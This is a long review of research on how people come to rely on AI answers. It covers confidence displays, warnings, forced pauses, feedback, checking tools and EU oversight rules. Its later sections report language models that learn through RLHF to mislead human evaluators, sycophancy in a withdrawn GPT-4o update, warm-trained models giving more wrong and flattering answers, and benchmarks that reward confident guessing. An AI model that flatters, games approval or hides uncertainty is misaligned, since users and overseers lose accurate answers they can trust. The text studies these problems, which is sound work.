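The message about the underconfident AI gave the example of an AI that is 70% confident but right 90% of the time. This should have encouraged people to rely on the AI more, but disuse did not fall significantly, and people's trust in its predictions dropped from 5.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. They seem to have concluded that an AI with inaccurate confidence scores must give inaccurate answers. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge AI as they judge colleagues, and read overconfidence as arrogance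 and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

The message may not have caused all of this, since people also got feedback on their answers and learned how accurate the AI was. The comparison with and without help is also less reliable than the comparison between scores, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a level of confidence but ran the two versions as separate experiments.

In principle, an error in the average confidence score is easier to fix than a misleading label. If every score is 10 points too high, the developer can subtract 10 before displaying it, without having to warn the user. Li and colleagues likewise regard calibrating the scores as the fundamental solution. Their "well-calibrated" AI had an average confidence of 70% and was right 70% of the time, but a correct average doesn't guarantee that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

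### Exaggeration and wording

Calibrated scores don't always lead to the best decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's accuracy, because people interpret probabilities poorly. Suppose clerks ignore any answer with a score below 90%, although they would do better to accept those at 80%. If the display showed 95% for those answers instead, the clerks would accept them and make better decisions, but the score would be false.

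Whoever chooses how to exaggerate the confidence scores needs to share the user's interests. Li and colleagues warn that someone with other interests could adjust the scores to steer users into choices that harm them.

Making scores easier to read is a more honest remedy. Fregosi and colleagues used words instead of percentages because researchers disagree about what percentages mean. Some studies have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* found that ordinal displays, which show levels in order, were more likely to calibrate how far people adopted a model's predictions.

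But simple labels lose information that some users need. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, a clerk should adopt the AI's answer only when it has more than a 91% chance of being right. If every answer above 80% is labeled "high", she can't tell which ones meet that threshold.

### Telling people about a system's limits

Designers can also warn people in advance about the kinds of mistake a system makes. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested five introductions to an AI that examines photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A representative sample of 418 people in the UK each judged 15 cases. For each case, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the photograph resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas of the photograph that had influenced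 the AI.

One group saw no example predictions beforehand. Three other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's output a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

Participants rated their trust in each prediction and how trustworthy it seemed, and estimated its accuracy. They never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study can't show whether any introduction helped them accept right ones or reject wrong ones. The three ratings were also so closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that participants may not have distinguished them.

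Ventura and colleagues conclude that only disclosing limits reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. They found no reliable effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system after adjusting for people's overall tendency to trust AI.

The disclosure raised trust. People who learned about the AI's sensitivity to small changes rated their trust in its predictions at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. Khastgir and colleagues found something similar in their driving study. In Li's experiments, by contrast, people trusted the AI less after learning that its confidence scores were wrong. The results may differ because Li's message discredited a number people saw beside every answer, while Ventura's described a weakness they might never notice in the cases they judged.

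Whether the higher trust was better calibrated depends on the benchmark. Ventura and colleagues used six, including the AI's accuracy and its recall (the share of melanomas it detected), and the calibration of trust differed significantly between the two groups on three of them. The disclosure group did not differ significantly from the group that had seen one confident and one unconfident prediction. This is the fairest comparison because their introductions differed only in the warning about small changes. The effect may therefore come from the examples and the warning together.

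The researchers also report that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Each participant judged one of five sets of cases. On average, the choice of set explained 30.6% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the benchmarks, and the introduction explained another 3.2%. They take this as a sign that participants noticed how well the AI was doing.

But some of that 30.6% would appear even if the set of cases people saw had no effect on their ratings. Suppose everyone rated every prediction 70 out of 100, and the AI was right in 60% of one set and 70% of another. People who saw the first set would be 10 points from the benchmark, and people who saw the second would be exactly on it. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%.

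Experience with the 15 cases did not measurably improve calibration. Average trust fell slightly from case to case, but the trend was no longer significant once the researchers took the introductions into account. They could not reliably model how calibration changed over time, so a modest improvement remains possible.

Participants had little to learn from because only the researchers knew which lesions were melanomas. A participant could judge 15 predictions without discovering that any was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, by contrast, the people who were better at choosing which of the chatbot's answers to accept received feedback on each puzzle as well as pay.

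## What makes people reject wrong outputs without rejecting right ones?

To reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, people need something that helps them tell the two apart, such as feedback on earlier answers, knowledge of where the system fails, or a quick way to check. Making people slower or warier mostly makes them accept fewer outputs of both kinds, though some experiments with forced pauses suggest that people also get slightly better at choosing which outputs to accept.

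### Warnings that lower all reliance

A general warning, such as "this system can make mistakes", is easy to add, but it can't show people which answers to reject because it is the same for every answer.

Suppose a warning leads Paul to adopt the AI's answer in 50% of their disagreements instead of 80%, and he still picks those cases at random. He now accepts 5 wrong answers instead of 8, but 10 right ones instead of 16, and his score falls from 78 to 75. His RAIR drops to 50% and his RSR rises to 50%, so they still add up to 100%.

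His manager's talk lowered his threshold for accepting the AI's answers, and the warning raises it. Both shift the threshold regardless of how reliable the AI is on the invoice in front of him, so his d′ stays at zero.

A warning can also make a skilled user less accurate. If it raised Ruth's threshold for accepting an answer by one standard deviation, she would accept about 3% of the wrong answers she disputes, down from 20%, but also only 61% of the right ones, down from 90%. She would get about 82 invoices right instead of 86.

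Lowering reliance can help, as raising it can. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the warning cuts Paul's expected loss from 44 to 35. His loss would fall further, to 20, if he ignored the AI in every disagreement, or to 12 if he learned what Ruth knows.

### Forced pauses

Some designers try to make people think before they accept an answer, using methods called cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine judgments. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) links them to the theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. A pause is supposed to move people from fast thinking to slow thinking.

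In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such pauses. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. In one design, they answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In the other two, they either waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. A third comparison had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried one or two of these designs.

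The researchers scripted the AI to miss the right ingredient in 3 of every 12 meals. The table gives the results for picking that ingredient, and its last row is a rough calculation from the first two.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
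| Right ingredient when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The pauses made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but accuracy over all the meals barely changed. The last row suggests this was because people also rejected slightly more right suggestions, which were three times as common. Even so, the pauses probably did more than a general warning would. With the pauses, people accepted 67% of right suggestions and 48% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for people who saw the suggestion at once. Both d′ values include suggestions that people would have agreed with anyway.

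When the AI was wrong, people with forced pauses still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly.

Pauses take time, and people found these designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its interface by customer ratings might well drop the pauses.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that pauses mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait found the best complete replacement 11% of the time with a pause and 2% without, while the others showed no significant gain. But on the simpler task of spotting the right ingredient, the two groups gained about equally (21 and 17 percentage points).

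Later results are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person study in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition.

The explanation people see after giving their own answer also matters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw the AI's choice with an ordinary explanation. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first.

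### Practice that reveals mistakes

Feedback can teach people where the AI makes mistakes, or where they make their own. Shaw and Nave's participants chose better among a chatbot's answers when they were paid and given feedback. A study by He and colleagues tested a short tutorial meant to help people judge their own skill more accurately, because people who overrate themselves may reject good advice. In the first six logic questions, participants who had overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who had judged their score correctly.

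About half the participants then took the tutorial of four more questions. The AI gave wrong advice on two of them. After each question, these participants saw the right answer and, if they had answered incorrectly, an explanation of why it was right and theirs was wrong. The rest answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone finished with another six questions.

The table follows the people in the tutorial group who had misjudged their first score.

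| First estimate of own score | People | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 50 | 46% → 51% | 24% → 36% | 29% → 52% |
| Too low | 37 | 73% → 55% | 68% → 45% | 72% → 30% |

He et al. conclude that the tutorial helped people who had overestimated themselves, though these gains missed their strict threshold for significance. They also conclude that it harmed people who had underestimated themselves, and suggest that these people learned how good they were and began to feel superior to the AI.

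Luck could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose everyone is equally skilled and always guesses that they got four of the six questions right. Those who happen to get five or six will count as underestimating themselves, and those who get three or fewer as overestimating. On the next six questions both groups will get the same average score, so the underestimators will seem to have declined and the overestimators to have improved, with or without a tutorial. People's estimates of their own scores also became more accurate, and the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But that analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so luck may explain part of this improvement too.

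This problem does not affect a comparison of everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, and there He et al. found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. They think the benefit to one group and the harm to the other may have cancelled out.

Lessons about the AI may be more useful than lessons about oneself. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, a brief session made people aware that a model may perform worse on some data than on other data. Afterwards, they relied less on the model for data unlike its training data, where they had relied on it too much. Paul needs this kind of lesson about new suppliers.

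Practice with feedback requires cases with known answers. An accounts department could use last year's audited invoices, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. The cases must also include enough of the AI's mistakes for people to notice a pattern.

### Cues only when reliance is about to go wrong

People stop noticing information that is always on the screen. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, participants kept over-relying on an AI even though a display continuously showed its reliability, and changed only when an additional signal drew their attention to the problem. Their system therefore gives a cue when it detects misplaced reliance. It detects this by counting a person's past mistakes in dividing tasks between themselves and the AI, regardless of the type of task.

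Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, present Pred-RC, a method that tries to prevent mistakes by deciding before each task whether to show the person a cue, such as the AI's confidence. It first estimates p, the probability that the AI will succeed at the task. A second model then uses the person's earlier tasks, choices and cues to predict how likely they are to hand the task to the AI with the cue (r₁) and without it (r₀).

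Pred-RC then compares how far each prediction lies from p. It shows the cue if

|r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p| > t,

where t is a threshold that the designer sets. If t is 0, the cue appears whenever it should bring the person's reliance closer to the AI's chance of success. A higher t reserves the cue for cases where it should make a bigger difference.

Fukuchi and Yamada tested the method on distorted images of letters and digits, like those websites use to keep out automated programs. For each of 60 images, participants chose whether to read the characters themselves or leave them to an AI, which could read about half the images. One participant had seen the AI fail three times in a row and had started reading the images himself. The AI had an 85.4% chance of reading his sixth image correctly. The model predicted a 34.9% chance that he would use the AI without a cue and a 65.7% chance with one. The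 cue would bring his likelihood of using the AI closer to the AI's chance of success, so Pred-RC displayed the AI's confidence. He chose the AI, which read the image correctly.

One image earlier, Pred-RC's model had wrongly predicted that he would almost certainly use the AI with or without a cue, although he had just seen the AI fail repeatedly. Pred-RC therefore showed no cue, and he did a task himself that the AI could have done.

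The researchers trained the prediction model on 151 people who had seen cues at random, and tested Pred-RC on another 52. People who saw random cues made worse choices when they saw fewer of them, but with Pred-RC, showing fewer cues made little difference. This comparison is suggestive, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. They collected the random-cue data first and used it for both training and comparison.

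Pred-RC's target is also questionable. It defines reliance as ideal when the chance that a person uses the AI equals the AI's chance of success. But people should use the AI exactly when it is better than they are at the task, and Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the method ignores the person's own ability. Participants correctly read 84.4% of the images they kept, so the man with the sixth image might have done about as well without the AI.

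To use such a system, an employer would also need to record enough of each worker's choices to train the model. If the AI changed, old records might no longer predict what workers would do.

### Tools for checking an answer

A tool that helps people check an AI's answer gives them evidence about that particular answer. A clerk's tool might open the contract at the right page or compare the bank details automatically, and a programmer's might run the AI's code against a set of tests. Because right answers pass the check and wrong ones fail it, people can reject more wrong answers without becoming more suspicious of the rest.

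Suppose the invoice AI comes with a tool that a clerk uses whenever she disagrees with it. In those 30 cases, the tool flags 8 of the AI's 10 wrong answers and 1 of its 20 right ones. If she follows the AI unless the tool flags its answer, she gets 27 of the 30 right, which makes 87 with the usual 60. She beats Ruth by one without knowing anything about new suppliers. But she won't find the 10 mistakes she shares with the AI unless she also checks the invoices they agree on, which would mean 100 checks instead of 30.

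The evidence for such tools is mostly indirect. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task, which suggests that a tool has to save work to be useful. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of data analysis in which users got better at verifying and steering the results when an AI broke its work into steps and assumptions they could edit. In another study it cites, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and fewest when they saw all of it. This supports letting people inspect all of an AI's working, although a long solution takes longer to check.

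People can also rely too much on a checking tool. If the clerk looks for errors only when the tool flags an answer, she will miss the 2 wrong answers it doesn't flag.

### Three methods compared

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three methods for advice from a language model. Each of 400 people recruited online answered two difficult law-school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right about half the time on the law-school questions and to range from much too low to much too high on the jars.

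One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with words highlighted in red or pink if the model had assigned them a low probability. The fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out the final answer themselves.

The table shows RAIR and RSR for each group. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as relying on it.

| Advice | Law: RAIR | Law: RSR | Law: sum | Jars: RAIR | Jars: RSR | Jars: sum |
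|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 110% | 91% | 15% | 106% |
| With reminder | 71% | 56% | 127% | 91% | 22% | 113% |
| Highlighted | 52% | 62% | 114% | 93% | 23% | 116% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 121% | 67% | 43% | 110% |

The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad reliance, and it did so only on the law-school questions. People who saw it accepted less bad advice without accepting less good advice. Leaving out the answer had the clearest drawback. On the jars, it raised RSR by 28 points but lowered RAIR by 24, presumably because some people ignored advice that they had to finish calculating. Relative to the time they spent on their first answer, people who got this incomplete advice also spent nearly twice as long on it as people who saw the advice in full.

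The reminder's success needs confirming. Its p-value was 0.04, but the researchers compared this ratio with the one for ordinary advice 12 times, across the three methods, the two tasks and, for the jars task, different definitions of reliance, so one such result could easily be chance. The same reminder also appeared on every answer, so it couldn't show people which ones were wrong. It may have prompted them to reread the argument, but they saw only four answers each, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a permanent notice.

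A higher RSR also meant less here than it does for the clerks. On the law-school questions, Bo and colleagues counted switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, so people could raise their RSR by keeping their own wrong answer. People got 36.0% of these questions right alone and 46.1% with advice, and none of the three methods changed accuracy significantly. They would have got 62.1% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

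All four groups answered before seeing any advice, so even the people given ordinary advice had to pause. The experiment therefore measures what the methods add to a pause, and the methods might have a larger effect on someone who sees a chatbot's answer straight away. The researchers also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so those who saw the reminder had few ways to verify anything.

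People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had chosen correctly. On the law-school questions, it rose more after wrong decisions about whether to take the advice than after right ones. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, but it didn't significantly improve their decisions about when to take it.

Other researchers have had similarly mixed results. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis counted 7 with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, 5 with a negative effect and 6 with no explicit effect. They list forced pauses and second opinions among the positive influences, and showing the AI's uncertainty among those with no effect. The negative influences include difficult tasks and poor first impressions, which are circumstances rather than remedies, so the 5 negative results aren't all failed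 attempts to help. The tally also weights small and large studies equally, and the studies define appropriate reliance differently.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand what they can and can't do, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. It must also let overseers stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, people's tendency to rely on such output automatically or too much.

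These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

There is little evidence that awareness alone improves oversight. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but planted errors still lowered their scores. That trial had no untrained group for comparison. The participants in Li's experiments who learned that their AI was overconfident followed fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Bo's reminder did better on one task and made no clear difference on the other. None of these experiments compared professional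 overseers who knew about automation bias with those who did not.

Chiang's session did reduce over-reliance, and it told people about a weakness of the model rather than a human one. Article 14 also requires overseers to understand a system's limitations.

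## How do a model's tone and training change how far people rely on it?

A friendly or confident tone can make people accept more of a model's answers without making those answers more accurate. Training can push a model towards such a tone, because developers often reward answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound convincing.

### Friendly chatbots

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it sounds more conversational, even if its answers are false. Their 477 participants believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools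 help, researchers find*).

People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the style suppressing people's usual doubts about machines, such as the belief that a machine can't detect emotions or make subjective judgments. A conversational style has no bearing on whether ginger cures cancer, so the extra trust is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

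Some participants also saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking the answer, which was optional for some and required for the rest. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. Those who chose to press it may have been more sceptical to begin with, though this is less of a worry for those who had to. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether checking would also have lowered trust in correct answers.

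In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, and people could search the web before choosing. Half the chatbots were neutral and half were warm. The warm version gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words, began with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

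People agreed with more of the warm chatbot's wrong answers (p = 0.030), while the increase for right answers was not quite significant (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth amplifies over-reliance. But warmth raised the odds of agreement by almost the same amount for right and wrong answers, roughly doubling them after adjusting for factors such as people's general trust in chatbots. We would expect this if warmth makes people more willing to accept any answer without changing how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for any effect is weak, since the increase was also not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (p = 0.077).

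Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The researchers gave the neutral chatbot no instructions about style, but people still rated it as fairly warm, so the experiment in effect compared a warm chatbot with a warmer one.

### Wording that expresses doubt

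A model can also lower people's reliance on it by expressing doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that got half the questions right, and all participants could look things up elsewhere. For two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

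People got 63.9% of the questions right when the AI's answers had no hedges and 72.8% when they had first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect (67.9%), which was not significant. People without the AI did best, with 74.2%, because half the AI's answers were wrong and nearly everyone in this group searched the internet instead.

The table shows how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, and the d′ calculated from these rates. For people without the AI, "agreed" means they gave the answer the AI would have given.

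| Group | Agreed when AI right | Agreed when AI wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.1 |
| AI, never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.9 |

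The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate a wrong answer. People in the first-person group agreed slightly less with hedged answers, whether right or wrong. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was the same with and without a hedge, but higher than that of people who never saw a hedge. Seeing occasional hedges may have made them check more. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. This analysis is tentative because the split into right and wrong answers was exploratory and the d′ values are rough calculations from group averages.

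First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no hedges. As with forced pauses, the version that led to better decisions was less popular. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, now suggests such hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

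Hedges can help much more if the model uses them when it is likely to be wrong. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played 50 rounds of a quiz about capital cities with an AI called Marvin. In each round, they either relied on Marvin's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or said they would look it up, which scored nothing. They then learned whether they had chosen well.

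For one group of 25 people, Marvin always sounded sure when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. They chose correctly 97% of the time. For a second group, Marvin sounded sure about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the last 30, when Marvin's wording was accurate again. For a third group, Marvin sounded unsure about five right answers early on. They did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. People seem to find it harder to recover from overconfident wording than from underconfident wording, although the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

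In a separate test, people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, as they did on answers that began "I'm certain". A model that never hedges therefore seems certain about everything. The nine models that Zhou and colleagues examined in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, rarely expressed either certainty or doubt unless asked to. Across all the prompts, only 53% of the answers with confident wording were right, compared with 32% of those with hedges. Confident answers were more likely to be right, but not often enough to justify relying on them 90% of the time.

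### Rewarding answers that people approve of

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge many answers, often by picking the better of two. The developer uses these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

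Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain how training on human feedback can go wrong. The developer wants correct answers, but a person with limited time can only judge which answers look correct, and the reward model can only learn to reproduce those judgments. If people tend to fall for a certain style of argument, the reward model will probably give that style higher scores too. The language model can then earn a higher reward by using it without being right more often.

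A simple formula shows the incentive. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right, h the share of right answers that people approve of, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve of. The overall approval rate is

approval = a × h + (1 − a) × f.

Suppose a firm trains its invoice AI on clerks' approval. The AI gets 80% of invoices right, and the clerks approve of 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 80%. If the wrong answers became more persuasive and the clerks approved of 80% of them, the rate would rise to 88%. To reach 88% through accuracy alone, the AI would have to get 96% of invoices right. Persuasive errors also reduce the reward for accuracy. Correcting one more answer in every 100 would raise the approval rate by half a percentage point at first, but by only a tenth of a point after the wrong answers became more persuasive.

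The formula doesn't show which way a real model will go, because that depends on whether training can more easily improve accuracy or persuasiveness. Zhou and colleagues found signs that training favours confident wording. They gave a publicly available reward model short phrases with no answer attached. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human judgments used to train this reward model, people chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. Some of the hedged text may have been worse in other ways, since models hedge more when they are wrong, but the reward model scored hedges lower even when there was no answer to judge.

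Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. When the reward model was trained on general human preferences, evaluators approved 70.2% of the wrong answers about stories, up from 46.7% before RLHF.

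Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the setup may have caused much of this. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the stories at all, so the language model could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the language model was exploiting the reward.

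The re-run covered only one of the three setups and left out the human evaluators, so the original finding could still hold for the programs. But the criticism fits the formula, because accuracy may be the easier way for a model to win approval if it can learn to be right, and otherwise it can only persuade. Developers should therefore worry most about tasks that are too hard for the model, the evaluators or both.

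Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real and has affected commercial systems when developers trained on ratings from users instead of paid evaluators. The best-known case involved sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Small trials had suggested that users liked the update, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

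This is good evidence that users' approval can reward flattery. It doesn't show how many wrong answers people accepted as a result.

### Training for warmth

Warmth can also make a model's answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies from 1,617 real conversations with language models to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original.

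The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. This is lower than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract, but the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time. Most models reply that it is a hoax when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response", according to a summary of the later version of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

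The gap in error rates between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Sad users may be especially likely to rely on a sympathetic reply, so the extra errors could reach the people least likely to question them. The study tested only models and did not measure how people responded.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. When they trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so extra training alone did not cause the damage. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored lower on general knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar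 but smaller and less consistent effect. The researchers point out that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and models may have learned this habit from human writing.

All five models date from 2024. Developers may since have found ways to make a model warm without this loss of accuracy, and the cold-style results suggest that style and accuracy don't have to conflict. The later title's wording, that warmth "can" reduce accuracy, fits the evidence better than the original's "makes them less reliable".

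### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also compare models on standard tests, and most of these give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods so confidently. A student who doesn't know an answer on an exam will guess if a wrong answer loses no more marks than a blank one, and the researchers, most of them at OpenAI, think that language models learn to do the same through training and testing.

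Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one guesses and gets 6 right, while the other replies "I don't know". If the test counts only right answers, the guesser wins by 76 to 70, despite giving 24 wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser scores 52 and the more honest model still scores 70.

More generally, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses m points and "I don't know" earns nothing, answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above m/(1 + m). This is the clerk's break-even rule, with m in place of the cost ratio c. With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. A test could therefore set its penalty to match the harm a wrong answer would do in use.

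Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main tests are scored. They think that adding separate tests for false statements would not be enough, because a model would still rise in the most prominent rankings by guessing. Their argument is mainly statistical and concerns models rather than users. The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest why guessing matters for users. When an AI supplied a made-up answer, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" themselves.

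### What developers say they want

Developers want their models to be pleasant to use. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", while Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. Both companies have also published honesty rules that are much closer to calibrating trust than to increasing it.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does, and not to flatter users or agree with them just to please them. The Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A test that gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" contradicts this ranking, which places giving no answer above giving a wrong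 one.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, to avoid sycophancy, and not to encourage people to depend on it when this isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it.

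That standard covers cases that calibration to reliability misses. A student who has a very accurate model write all her essays may still regret it later. But a person can endorse a habit of relying on answers that are often wrong if she never finds out about the errors, so the standard can't replace a check on accuracy.

Rules like these describe what a company is aiming for, and its models may behave differently. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. In August 2025, it reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5% for GPT-4o. This suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. However, OpenAI chose the prompts itself, and a lower rate of sycophancy doesn't show that users are better at spotting wrong answers.

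### When warmth helps

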